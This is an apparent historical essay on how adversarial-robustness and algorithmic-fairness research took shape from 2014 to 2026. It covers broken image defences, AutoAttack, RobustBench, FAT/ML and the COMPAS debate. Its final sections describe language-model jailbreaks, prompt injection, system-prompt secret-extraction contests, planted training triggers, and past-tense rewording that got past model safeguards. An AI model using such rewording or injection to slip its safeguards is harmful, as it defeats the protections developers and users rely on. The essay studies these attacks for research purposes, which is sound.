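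Goodfellow had hoped that researchers would find a simple idea that solved the toy game and also worked on inputs that are harder to score. By his own account, the results up to 2018 were disappointing, because the best defences came from training directly against the attacks in the test and did not work outside the game's limit. He encouraged his audience to add other kinds of attack, study messier real problems and look beyond images. His defence of the game therefore supports using it temporarily, as long as researchers keep checking whether success carries over to other problems.

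Goodfellow and his co-authors disagreed about how researchers should treat a defence that makes a network worse on ordinary images. Most of them thought such a defence should normally count as making the network less secure, because an attacker can keep sending ordinary images until one fails. Goodfellow thought it mattered more how easily an attacker could find a mistake and repeat it. A rare mistake that an attacker can produce on demand may be worse than many unpredictable ones. On his view, the right trade-off would depend on how often a system is attacked, which the norm-bounded game leaves out.

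### Where the rules came from

The game cannot have originated with the 2017 competition, because the per-pixel limit was in print by the end of 2014 and versions of the formula followed in 2015. The only dedicated venues before the competition were the security workshops, where researchers framed the problem differently. The two papers that introduced adversarial examples and the per-pixel limit went to ICLR, but both were public before the conference met, and ICLR covered deep learning as a whole. Its reviewers could have spread the game by accepting papers that followed it. At least seven of the papers in Gilmer and colleagues' survey appeared there in 2018. Nobody has compared them with the papers ICLR rejected, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers favoured the standard rules or received few papers that used other rules.

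Later papers more likely copied the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 directly from the paper by Mądry and colleagues than took it from the competition. The competition's organisers controlled its rules and so had the means to influence later work, but they used larger, ImageNet-style images and four different limits. Mądry and colleagues used the 8/255 limit, published their code and invited other researchers to attack their networks. With these resources and free software such as CleverHans, a newcomer had everything needed to start working on the problem without going to a meeting. At most, the competition confirmed the per-pixel limit and gave more people a reason to work on it.

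Security researchers found much the same gradient attack at about the same time as machine learning researchers but framed the problem differently, so the per-pixel limit did not follow from the weakness itself. Part of the difference surely comes from the material, since changing every pixel slightly makes sense for a photograph but very little for a PDF file. But Gilmer and colleagues found at least two papers on malware that had adopted the norm-bounded approach and limited how many of a file's measured features the attacker could change. Real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit, so its use in these papers is easier to explain by imitation than by the demands of the task.

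None of this yet amounts to lock-in. The main critique came out only in mid-2018, so researchers had hardly had time to respond. Researchers concerned mainly with security could already have switched to spam or malware, where both attackers and data existed, but for image recognition there was no obvious replacement. Gilmer and colleagues suggested testing networks on kinds of alteration they had not been trained to resist, and Goodfellow named a practical benchmark for more realistic attacks as one of the best things anyone could contribute.

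## Fairness from 2014 to 2018: from a one-day workshop to a conference

Fairness researchers had a dedicated venue early, unlike the deep learning researchers who settled on the norm-bounded game. The first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) took place in December 2014, about a year and a half before the news investigation that made the subject famous. People from that workshop opened a conference in February 2018. They had a better chance than most organisers to decide what their field would work on, although data miners, many of them in Europe, had been studying discrimination by algorithms since 2008.

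### Discrimination-aware data mining

A bank's software might learn from past loans that applicants with certain postcodes are bad risks. *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that deleting the column that records race is not enough to prevent discrimination, because a rule about a postcode can exclude black applicants if most people who live there are black. This is called redlining, after the red lines that surveyors once drew on maps of American cities, mostly around black neighbourhoods, to warn lenders away. Pedreschi and colleagues worked out formally when a seemingly neutral rule has this effect, and tested their method on the German Credit dataset.

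Berendt's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic discrimination* (2020) credits them with the first formal analysis of the problem in data science. Later research tried to find discrimination in existing records and to stop models from reproducing it. Researchers often took their measures of discrimination from law. American regulators, for example, use an 80% rule, which compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. An employer who hires 30% of white applicants and 20% of black applicants fails the rule, because the ratio of the two rates is 67%, which is below 80%.

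By 2011 these researchers had a broad agenda. *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011), a statement by twelve computer scientists and lawyers, listed ten research questions. The first questions were how to define fairness and how to measure whether discrimination had taken place. Others concerned transparency, how authorities could check a claim that software is fair, and why companies would make the effort. The statement treated privacy and discrimination as two aspects of the same problem, and a 2012 workshop at a data mining conference had both words in its title. At about the same time, Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and others were formalising fairness in the United States.

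### Montreal, 12 December 2014

Hardt, then at IBM, organised FAT/ML with Solon Barocas, a Princeton postdoc whose doctorate was in media and communication. The workshop was one of 37 that NIPS hosted over two days. Their proposal, printed in the workshop book (NIPS, 2014), first describes a workshop "on fairness in machine learning" and mentions accountability and transparency later.

Hardt and Barocas gave a political reason for holding the workshop. Earlier that year, President Obama had ordered a 90-day review of big data, and the resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. The report called for more technical expertise to prevent this, and Hardt and Barocas wrote in their proposal, "Our workshop takes up this call." Another version of their abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, also mentions the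 report's concern that opaque algorithms threaten people's autonomy.

They put four groups of questions to machine learning researchers:

- How can a classifier stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and which formal fairness properties are meaningful?
- How can researchers design classifiers that are expressive but easy to interpret?
- Does a classifier remain accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on?
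- Are there practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy?

Only one of these is about fairness metrics, and the programme appears to have been broader still. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who was writing a book about harmful models, described it on her blog mathbabe in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), though she missed the first two talks. Hanna Wallach, one of the speakers, wanted social scientists to work alongside machine learning specialists. Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had created fake web users who differed only in gender, and found that Google showed the men far more advertisements for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. They could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed cryptographic records that would prove an organisation had applied the same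 algorithm to everybody, whether or not the algorithm itself was fair.

Sorelle Friedler presented the work closest to later research on metrics. With Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, she had defined precisely when a dataset no longer reveals a person's group. One of their remedies was to rank people within their group and use only that rank. A mathematics department, for example, could then admit the top women and the top men separately. O'Neil pointed out that this amounted to affirmative action, and saw that as an argument for it.

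The audience also discussed how to reach politicians, in a session led by David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who worked with civil rights groups in Washington. The participants concluded that people respond to stories, especially ones with innocent victims, and O'Neil wrote that they were "on the look-out" for some. She also recalled that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else was thinking about them, as far as she knew. The European statement dates from the same year, which suggests that the two groups knew little of each other.

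### ProPublica's investigation

In May 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. They found that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones, and white defendants as low risk far more often than black ones. The company that made COMPAS replied that the tool's labels were equally reliable for both races. Among defendants labelled high risk, about the same share of each race went on to reoffend.

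Academics joined the debate within months. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan released *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) in September. In October, four researchers argued in the *Washington Post* that the charge of bias was less clear than it seemed, and Alexandra Chouldechova released *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). All of this was public before the third FAT/ML workshop met in New York on 18 November.

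The speakers in Montreal had each used their own example, such as job advertisements, school dropouts or credit scores. COMPAS became an example that everyone in the community knew. Its victims were identifiable, the company behind it disputed the charge of bias, and anyone could check the calculations because ProPublica released the data.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and the company measured different things. ProPublica measured what share of the people who did not reoffend had been labelled high risk by the tool, which is the false positive rate (FPR). The company measured what share of the people labelled high risk did reoffend, which is the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision.

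Two more quantities connect these measures. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk. In a group of *N* people:

1. *pN* people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a precision of 70%, for example, there are three wrong flags for every seven correct ones.
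3. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose a tool has a precision and a true positive rate of 70% in two groups of 1,000 people:

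| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 150 | 90 |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A designer can make the false positive rates equal, but doing so makes the tool worse in another way. If she raises group B's rate to 30% and the tool still catches 70% of that group's reoffenders, it wrongly flags 210 people in group B, and only half of those it labels high-risk there reoffend. If she instead lowers group A's rate to 13% and keeps precision at 70%, the tool catches just 30% of group A's reoffenders.

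Chouldechova reports that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended. With those base rates, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants even if precision and the true positive rate were the same for both groups.

Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a similar result for risk scores, where the tool gives each person a probability. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 40% of the people in each group who receive a score of 40% reoffend. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a calibrated tool can also give reoffenders the same average score in every group, and do the same for non-reoffenders, only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

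A calibrated score usually gives two groups different false positive and false negative rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a single cut-off, the false positive rate is 27% in the first group and 9% in the second, and the tool misses 28% of the people it should flag in the first group and 53% in the second. Lowering the cut-off for the second group nearly equalizes both error rates, but on those figures the tool's precision for that group drops from 69% to about 54%.

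### What the theorem made easy to study

The formula takes a few lines of algebra, and a reviewer can check it without knowing anything about courts. It also gave researchers many well-defined problems. They could look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies one of the criteria, calculate how much each one reduces accuracy, or look for further conflicts, as *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) did by comparing how often COMPAS labelled each race high risk with how often members of that race reoffended. Chouldechova went on to examine what unequal error rates would do in a hypothetical system that bases sentences on risk. Kitcher's model of how researchers divide up their work assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, which is nearly true for problems like these.

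No theorem can answer the harder question of which measures have anything to do with fairness. Some researchers openly declined to address it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes a paper by Richard Berk and colleagues, which says that "no effort is made here to translate formal definitions of fairness" into philosophical or legal notions. The 2020 paper argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. It adds that base rates differ far more between men and women than between races, so anyone who demands equal rates must decide for which groups. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017) had already urged the field to adopt a normative definition of fairness and to involve a broader community in choosing it.

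The formula also takes the base rate as given. Courts have records of arrests, not of crimes, so a group that the police watch more closely will tend to have a higher recorded rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that black defendants in the COMPAS data had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive rate in predictions of violent crime. Heavier surveillance could produce that pattern, although the paper presents the pattern as an illustration, not proof of the cause.

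### The first FAT* conference

Related workshops were multiplying by then. Arvind Narayanan and Alan Mislove held one on Data and Algorithmic Transparency in New York the day after FAT/ML's 2016 meeting. *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, the announcement from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that FAT/ML developed techniques for people who build algorithms, while the new workshop would investigate existing systems, typically from the outside. Other workshops covered recommender systems (FAT/REC), ethics in language processing, and the web (FAT/WEB).

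The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAT*, opened at New York University's law school on 23 February 2018. The asterisk is a programmer's wildcard, standing for whatever might follow the three words. The conference, now called FAccT, announced over 450 attendees for the two days, and registration filled up and had a waiting list. Its organisers described it as building on FAT/ML, FAT/REC and the workshops on transparency and on language processing. It brought these communities together, though FAT/ML still called for papers for a fifth workshop, to be held in Stockholm that July.

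The FAT* call for papers invited work from computer science, statistics, the humanities and law. Reviewers worked in six tracks, one of which covered law, policy and social science. Authors could publish only an abstract in the proceedings, which left them free to send the full paper to a journal. danah boyd, who co-chaired the law and social science track, told internet researchers that this option was "key", because in their disciplines a conference paper counts for much less than in computer science.

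The programme had 17 papers and six tutorials. Some tutorials explained matters such as pre-trial detention to computer scientists, and others, including Narayanan's "21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics", explained technical ideas to social scientists. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gave a keynote on what makes discrimination wrong. One prize for best paper was for a technical contribution and the other was for a contribution both technical and interdisciplinary, so a purely legal or sociological paper would have fitted neither description. The first went to Menon and Williamson's study of how much a fairness requirement reduces accuracy. The second went to Chouldechova and colleagues for a case study of a tool that helps to screen calls to a child protection hotline.

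### Benthall's criticism

In *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, Sebastian Benthall called the conference successful and full of promise but criticised its politics. He saw a strong tendency towards the "mathematization of ethics", with Menon and Williamson's paper as his main example. He wrote that computer scientists had discovered something people in other disciplines had long known, that definitions of fairness conflict and choosing between them is therefore political.

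His larger complaint was that well-intentioned people were seeking technical fixes to systemic social and economic problems. A technology company can be unfair for reasons unrelated to its algorithms, such as the need to make a profit. Yet few papers criticised the big companies directly, and many studied software used by local governments. Google and Facebook were among the conference's funders, though Benthall does not connect the two. He suggested adding a J, for justice, to the conference's name.

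Benthall gives an example of the difficulty. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown that commercial face analysis systems worked worst on darker-skinned women, and they reported that some of the companies had since improved their products. Some of the audience saw this as a victory for accountability, but others found it hard to celebrate better technology for automated surveillance. Comparing accuracy across groups can show the improvement, but not whether anyone should be using the system.

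His description fits some papers better than others. At least three of the 17 examined commercial systems: the one by Buolamwini and Gebru, and two on online advertising and personalisation. Benthall also praised a paper by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues that questioned the assumptions behind risk assessment in criminal justice. The organisers had accepted that paper along with the ones he objected to, so the conference included critics of the statistical approach from the start.

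### Where the name, the metrics and the leadership came from

The concerns in FAT/ML's name predate the workshop. The 2011 statement already covered fairness and transparency, and its questions about checking and auditing software overlap with what FAT/ML called accountability. The spread of the three words as a set is much easier to trace to venues than the concerns themselves are. The organisers of FAT/REC and FAT/WEB reused the three words, and the FAT* call sorted its topics under them. The FAT* chairs acknowledged that they had borrowed "liberally" from FAT/ML's 2017 call and four others.

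The new name also changed the field's priorities. Privacy had been half of the European agenda, but Hardt and Barocas left it out of their title, and the FAT* call listed it as one of seven entries under accountability. Privacy still had a place at the conference, where the opening session in 2018 was on online discrimination and privacy, and privacy researchers already had conferences of their own. The older name gradually fell out of use. *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) still listed discrimination-aware data mining and FAT/ML as separate communities, but a year later several of the data miners were on the FAT* programme committee.

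The statistical framing is much older than FAT/ML. Pedreschi and colleagues proposed metrics in 2008, and Berendt notes that experts on educational testing had argued over the right measure of fairness long before that. The data miners seem to have arrived at metrics with little help from FAT/ML's founders, which suggests that both groups turned to metrics because of how computer scientists and statisticians are trained. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) date the explosion of academic interest to the previous two years, which suggests that COMPAS had more to do with it than the first workshop in Montreal.

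Organisers could strengthen this framing. They asked for formal fairness properties in the 2014 abstract and required a technical contribution for both prizes in 2018. But they also invited lawyers and gave them a track, so the venue's influence worked both for and against this framing. The evidence shows at most that FAT/ML and FAT* endorsed a statistical approach that was already popular.

The evidence for the founding group's standing is stronger. O'Neil's report names 13 people, including herself, as presenters, co-authors or panellists. By 2018 seven of them were chairs or committee members at FAT*, including Friedler, who co-chaired the programme committee. Barocas was general chair. Ten of the 17 accepted papers had at least one author who was a chair or committee member, so the people running the conference overlapped considerably with those presenting at it. This is not evidence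 of favouritism, because reviewers did not see authors' names and a committee of 46 in such a small field was bound to include many of its most active researchers.

The centre of the field had also moved to the United States. Fourteen of the 15 track chairs worked at American institutions. Salvatore Ruggieri, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, and Tal Zarsky, who had signed the 2011 statement, were ordinary committee members. The organisers' preferences may not explain the whole shift, since a conference in New York would naturally draw on local researchers and COMPAS was an American scandal.

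The founders also owed their standing to work outside these meetings. In 2014 Barocas had already won a prize from privacy law scholars for work on unintentional discrimination. Hardt is not listed among the 2018 chairs or committee members, but Laufer and colleagues later found that one of his papers was the most cited in the conference's cluster of work on fairness and machine learning. He and Barocas also taught the fairness tutorial at NIPS in December 2017, where they could reach machine learning researchers who had never been to FAT/ML.

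## Robustness research since 2018: repairing the tests and changing the problem

By 2018 robustness researchers had settled on the norm-bounded game, although Gilmer and colleagues had argued that few real attackers would follow its rules. A more pressing problem was that many published scores were wrong, so researchers spent the next few years repairing their tests. Many then turned to language models, for which nobody has found an equally simple game.

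### Seven of nine defences

About three months before the 2018 ICLR conference, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported on nine defences that the conference had just accepted. The developers of all nine argued that their methods withstood an attacker who knows everything about the network. Athalye and colleagues left out two other defences that came with mathematical proofs.

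Seven of the nine defences blocked the standard attack without removing the images that fool the network. An attacker usually finds a damaging change to an image by following the gradient. These defences made the gradient useless, for example by rounding off pixel values or changing the image at random before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues estimated the gradient in other ways and defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

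One of the six was the randomised defence that had come second in the 2017 NIPS competition. Its designers' strongest attack had reduced its accuracy to 32.8%, and the new attack reduced it to zero. Another team had combined a coarser encoding of pixel values with adversarial training, the method Mądry and colleagues used, in which a network learns from altered images. The team reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when changes to the images were kept to about the usual limit. The new attack reduced this to 30%. Mądry's network, which didn't have the extra encoding, kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

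Only adversarial training and a closely related method held up. Athalye and colleagues tested each defence within the limits its own paper had set, so nobody could object that they had changed the rules to beat it. Their work therefore corrected the reported results without changing the problem. ICLR's reviewers had accepted the faulty claims, and three researchers corrected them on their own initiative. ICML then published their paper and gave it a best paper award.

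### Written rules, and thirteen more failures

A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) set out how to test a defence properly. Two of its nine authors, Carlini and Athalye, had helped break the ICLR defences. The others included Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry, who between them had introduced the per-pixel limit, run the 2017 competition and written the best-known version of the game's formula.

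They asked researchers to begin with a threat model, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Researchers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, although the defender may keep a replaceable secret such as a fresh random number. Most importantly, the designers of a defence should test it themselves with adaptive attacks, which are built specifically to defeat that defence. Existing attacks on their default settings are not enough, because their inventors tuned them against earlier defences.

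The guidelines also give reasons unrelated to criminals for studying worst cases. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while a deliberate search may find it. Carlini and colleagues accepted that the norm-bounded game was "highly limited" and did not match real threats, but they still thought it useful as a minimum test, as Goodfellow had argued the year before.

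Researchers had already begun to follow some of this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to find out whether this change had made defences more robust. They defeated all thirteen, and most added no robustness.

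Designers typically tested a new defence by reusing an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one, without tailoring it to the new defence. The tools for a stronger attack already existed, and the attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of every defence before publishing. One team did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

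Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so this is not a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that a rule can become standard practice without achieving its purpose. By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence had a section on adaptive attacks, and a reviewer could learn little from its presence.

### A standard test and a leaderboard

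Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. A month later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, released an automated test called AutoAttack. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum that any new defence should pass and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

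AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. Three use the gradient and the fourth does not, so a defense that hides the gradient is less likely to stop all four. Users have no settings to adjust, which removes the most common way of accidentally making a defense look stronger than it is.

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 30 images out of 100. The network's average accuracy is 70%, but if the attacks succeed on different images, it classifies only 40 correctly under both. The organisers of the 2017 competition had ranked defences by their average accuracy across attacks. AutoAttack's score is much closer to the worst case in the game's formula.

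Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. A version that needed slightly more computation gave a lower score than the original paper reported for all but one model. The standard version lowered 13 of the scores by more than ten percentage points.

Later in 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the results on a public leaderboard. They run AutoAttack on each model themselves, and they invite other people to attack the entries and record the lowest score anybody has obtained. The leaderboard has separate rankings for different datasets and norms. On CIFAR-10, its main ranking uses the limit of 8/255 per pixel that Mądry and colleagues had used. The best entries have improved a good deal:

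| CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The second row shows that Mądry and colleagues' result has held up well. They originally reported 45.8% under their own 20-step attack, and years of stronger attacks have lowered that figure by less than two points. Other teams' claims held up much less well. RobustBench lists one defence from the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision and one from ICLR 2020 that each score below 0.3%.

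Researchers still need to design attacks for individual defences, because automated tests can miss weaknesses. In 2024 a team added a component to the network that now leads the table and raised its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack designed for the new component then lowered the score to 73.10%, below what it had been without the component. A 2021 defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% in the same way. These errors of two to seven points are much smaller than those of 2018, when defences with impressive scores fell to zero.

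### What the leaderboard left in place

Croce and colleagues achieved this reliability by excluding networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly and networks that run a search before each answer. They argued that most such defences only make the standard attacks harder to run. They acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them once someone found a reliable way to test these designs. Until then, even a good defence of one of these kinds would have been left off the main table.

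They also took their limits from earlier papers, and called robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. RobustBench also ranks models on ordinary damage to images, such as blur and bad weather, but that test has no attacker. Researchers who wanted to study intelligent attackers still had a strong reason to choose the norm-bounded rules, because they could compare their results with dozens of earlier models only under those rules.

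*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objected that the usual limit of 8/255 is too generous. At that limit, AutoAttack alters images so heavily that even simple detectors can spot nearly all of them, so the attack would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair complaint about realism, but AutoAttack does not try to avoid detectors. An attacker who knew about the detector would choose different changes, and the 2019 guidelines reject tests against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

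Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found a more serious problem with the same limit. They trained the network at the top of the table, measured how robustness grows with network size and the amount of data, and predicted that it will level off at about 90%. In a small study, they also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the images no longer match their labels. Goodfellow argued for the norm because it allows automatic scoring, but that scoring is reliable only if the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged, and at 8/255 the alteration sometimes changes the correct answer for these tiny photographs.

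Reaching the top of the table also came to require a lot of computing power. The leading network trained on 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 for each of the 50,000 real photographs in CIFAR-10's training set. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* observes that the best models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. A student with a single graphics card can still test an idea on a small network, but the result will rank far down the table.

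### Whether anyone still plays

Researchers were still using the norm-bounded test in 2025 and 2026. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, and reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its network scored 51.31% under a common 50-step attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack, so testing with AutoAttack still prevents researchers from overstating robustness. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) uses AutoAttack to compare networks trained on very small synthetic datasets. *Auto-ART* (2026) tries an automated testing tool on ten models from the RobustBench table.

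The most thorough of the recent papers is an audit. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated what robustness costs on ordinary images for 186 models from RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 models under the per-pixel limit were on average 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, the gap was 17.5 points. Bunzel points out that papers rarely report this comparison, so a company considering a defence with 84% accuracy cannot tell whether it is giving up two points or ten. Gilmer and most of his co-authors had worried about this cost in 2018. (Bunzel also names as the most robust model the one whose score fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, because he uses the automated figure.)

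These four papers show that the test is still in use, but not how common it is, and two of them study existing models without proposing a new defence. The dates on the leaderboard suggest a decline. Of its 98 CIFAR-10 entries under the per-pixel limit, 66 date from 2019 to 2021, 17 from 2022 and 14 from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 it had none from 2025 or later. Falling interest may not explain all of the decline, because the people who run the leaderboard may have become slower to add models, and a new record now requires a lot of computing power. Even so, the norm-bounded game seems to be turning from a contest into a routine check that researchers run in work that has another purpose.

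### SaTML

Until 2023 a researcher with a paper on attacks had to choose between machine learning conferences, security conferences and small workshops such as AISec. That February the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers held the first Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), in Raleigh, North Carolina. Its stated aim was to help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community". The phrase implies that no such community existed, which fits the field's history, since two groups had found the same weakness and mostly ignored each other's papers. Nicolas Papernot, one of the conference's founders, had published at both machine learning and security conferences and co-wrote the 2019 guidelines.

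SaTML's call for papers covers attacks, defences and the verification of machine learning systems, as well as privacy, fairness and interpretability, without favouring a particular threat model. It invites position papers and surveys as well as new results, so researchers have a recognised way to argue that the field is working on the wrong problem.

The organisers have also used competitions to promote problems other than the norm-bounded game. In one of the 2024 contests, teams wrote defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret hidden in its instructions, and other teams then tried to extract it. Every defence failed at least once. In another contest that year, entrants searched for triggers that the organisers had planted in language models during training. Both contests had a checkable answer, as the norm-bounded game does, but neither limited how much of an input an attacker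 could change.

SaTML cannot have caused the earlier framing, which was at least five years old when the conference first met. It also did not start the move to language models, which was under way throughout machine learning. By its fourth meeting, in Munich in March 2026, much of the research on attacks and defences had already shifted to language models, and some leading researchers in the field doubted that the change had been good for the science.

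### Two complaints about language models

Language models brought new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers tried to prevent. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make it do something its user never asked for.

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that problems like these are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones. The paper's first version, from February 2025, had a milder title, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Two of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, led the re-examination of the thirteen defences.

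Their case rests on what a researcher has to decide before running a test:

- With images, an attack succeeds if the network gives the wrong label. With a jailbreak, somebody has to judge whether the output is harmful, and even people find it hard to tell whether a set of instructions for something dangerous would really work.
- An altered picture of a cat has to remain a picture of a cat, which gives researchers a reason to limit the change. A model should never produce certain content whatever the prompt, so no natural limit exists.
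- A program can search for the worst change to an image by following the gradient. Text consists of separate words, so this works badly, and skilled people still find better attacks than the programs do.
- Researchers can download an image classifier and attack the same one years later. Companies update their language models without notice, so an attack may stop working for reasons that no outsider can determine.

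Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence built on a similar filter can then get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge fail to detect the same harmful outputs. They warn that the field, which failed to solve even the simple version of the problem in ten years, may spend another decade on the hard version without meaningful progress.

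The other position paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), came out at about the same time and makes much the same diagnosis, but puts more emphasis on a remedy. Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to study narrow problems with answers that a computer can verify. A test could check only whether an attack makes a model use slurs, since finding a slur in a text is far easier than judging harm in general. They also want separate scores for separate harms, models that anyone can download, and shared leaderboards.

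Their best example is a model trained to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The researcher planted that input, so she knows a successful attack exists, and if an attack program fails to find it, the program is too weak. In an ordinary jailbreak test, a failed attack could equally mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak, and confusing the two led to the false claims of 2018.

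The two papers differ mainly in their tolerance for messy work. Rando and colleagues think a paper should state whether it is about real security or scientific understanding. They consider it worthwhile to demonstrate an attack when the harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure it precisely. For scientific work, they recommend formal, well-defined problems. Schwinn and colleagues call their approach complementary to broader tests, but they want universities to give it priority and leave the newest commercial models largely to industry.

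Schwinn and colleagues give a good argument against their own position. People discovered that rewording a forbidden request in the past tense was enough to get past the safeguards of most leading models, and the automated attacks of the time had missed this. If the field had confined itself to a well-defined benchmark, its scores might have kept improving while anyone could still get round the defence by rewording a request.

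### A trap or a discipline

The old framing did make claims easier to disprove than they are in language model research. If a defence was said to keep 80% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031, Athalye and colleagues could prove the claim false without discussing what security means. When someone breaks a jailbreak defence, its designers can always reply that the output was not really harmful or that the attack was unfair. Schwinn and colleagues also doubt that outsiders will re-examine language model defences as often as they did image defences, because the models cost much more to run and attacks take more work. The re-examination that exposed the errors of 2018 and 2020 may therefore not happen again.

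Goodfellow had hoped that the game would lead to a simple idea that also worked outside it, but eight years later the leading method is still adversarial training, with far more data and computing power. Schwinn and colleagues note that defences that do well against changes limited by a norm may still fail against a change of colour or simulated weather. They blame much of the field's lack of progress on researchers narrowly pursuing better benchmark numbers without testing carefully enough. The remedies they propose include more leaderboards, which would help with the testing but could encourage the same pursuit.

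The useful parts of the discipline were a precise claim, an attacker who knows the defence and a result that a computer can score. None of these depended on the norm, since the hidden key provides all three without limiting how much an attacker may change. Rando and colleagues remark that researchers could have defined similar toy problems for language models, for instance by allowing attackers to add only a prefix of fixed length, but largely chose not to. Some researchers seem to have dropped the discipline along with the norm because they had only used the two together.

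Robustness researchers as a group were not locked into norm-bounded tests. Carlini and Tramèr, who had spent years on norm-bounded defences, moved to language models with many of their colleagues and stopped using the norm where it made no sense. The case for lock-in is stronger within image classification. The main objections date from 2018, and by 2019 other researchers had released tests that altered images in ways a network had not seen in training, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. Yet papers from 2025 and 2026 still report CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, in some cases because it is the only score that earlier papers also report.

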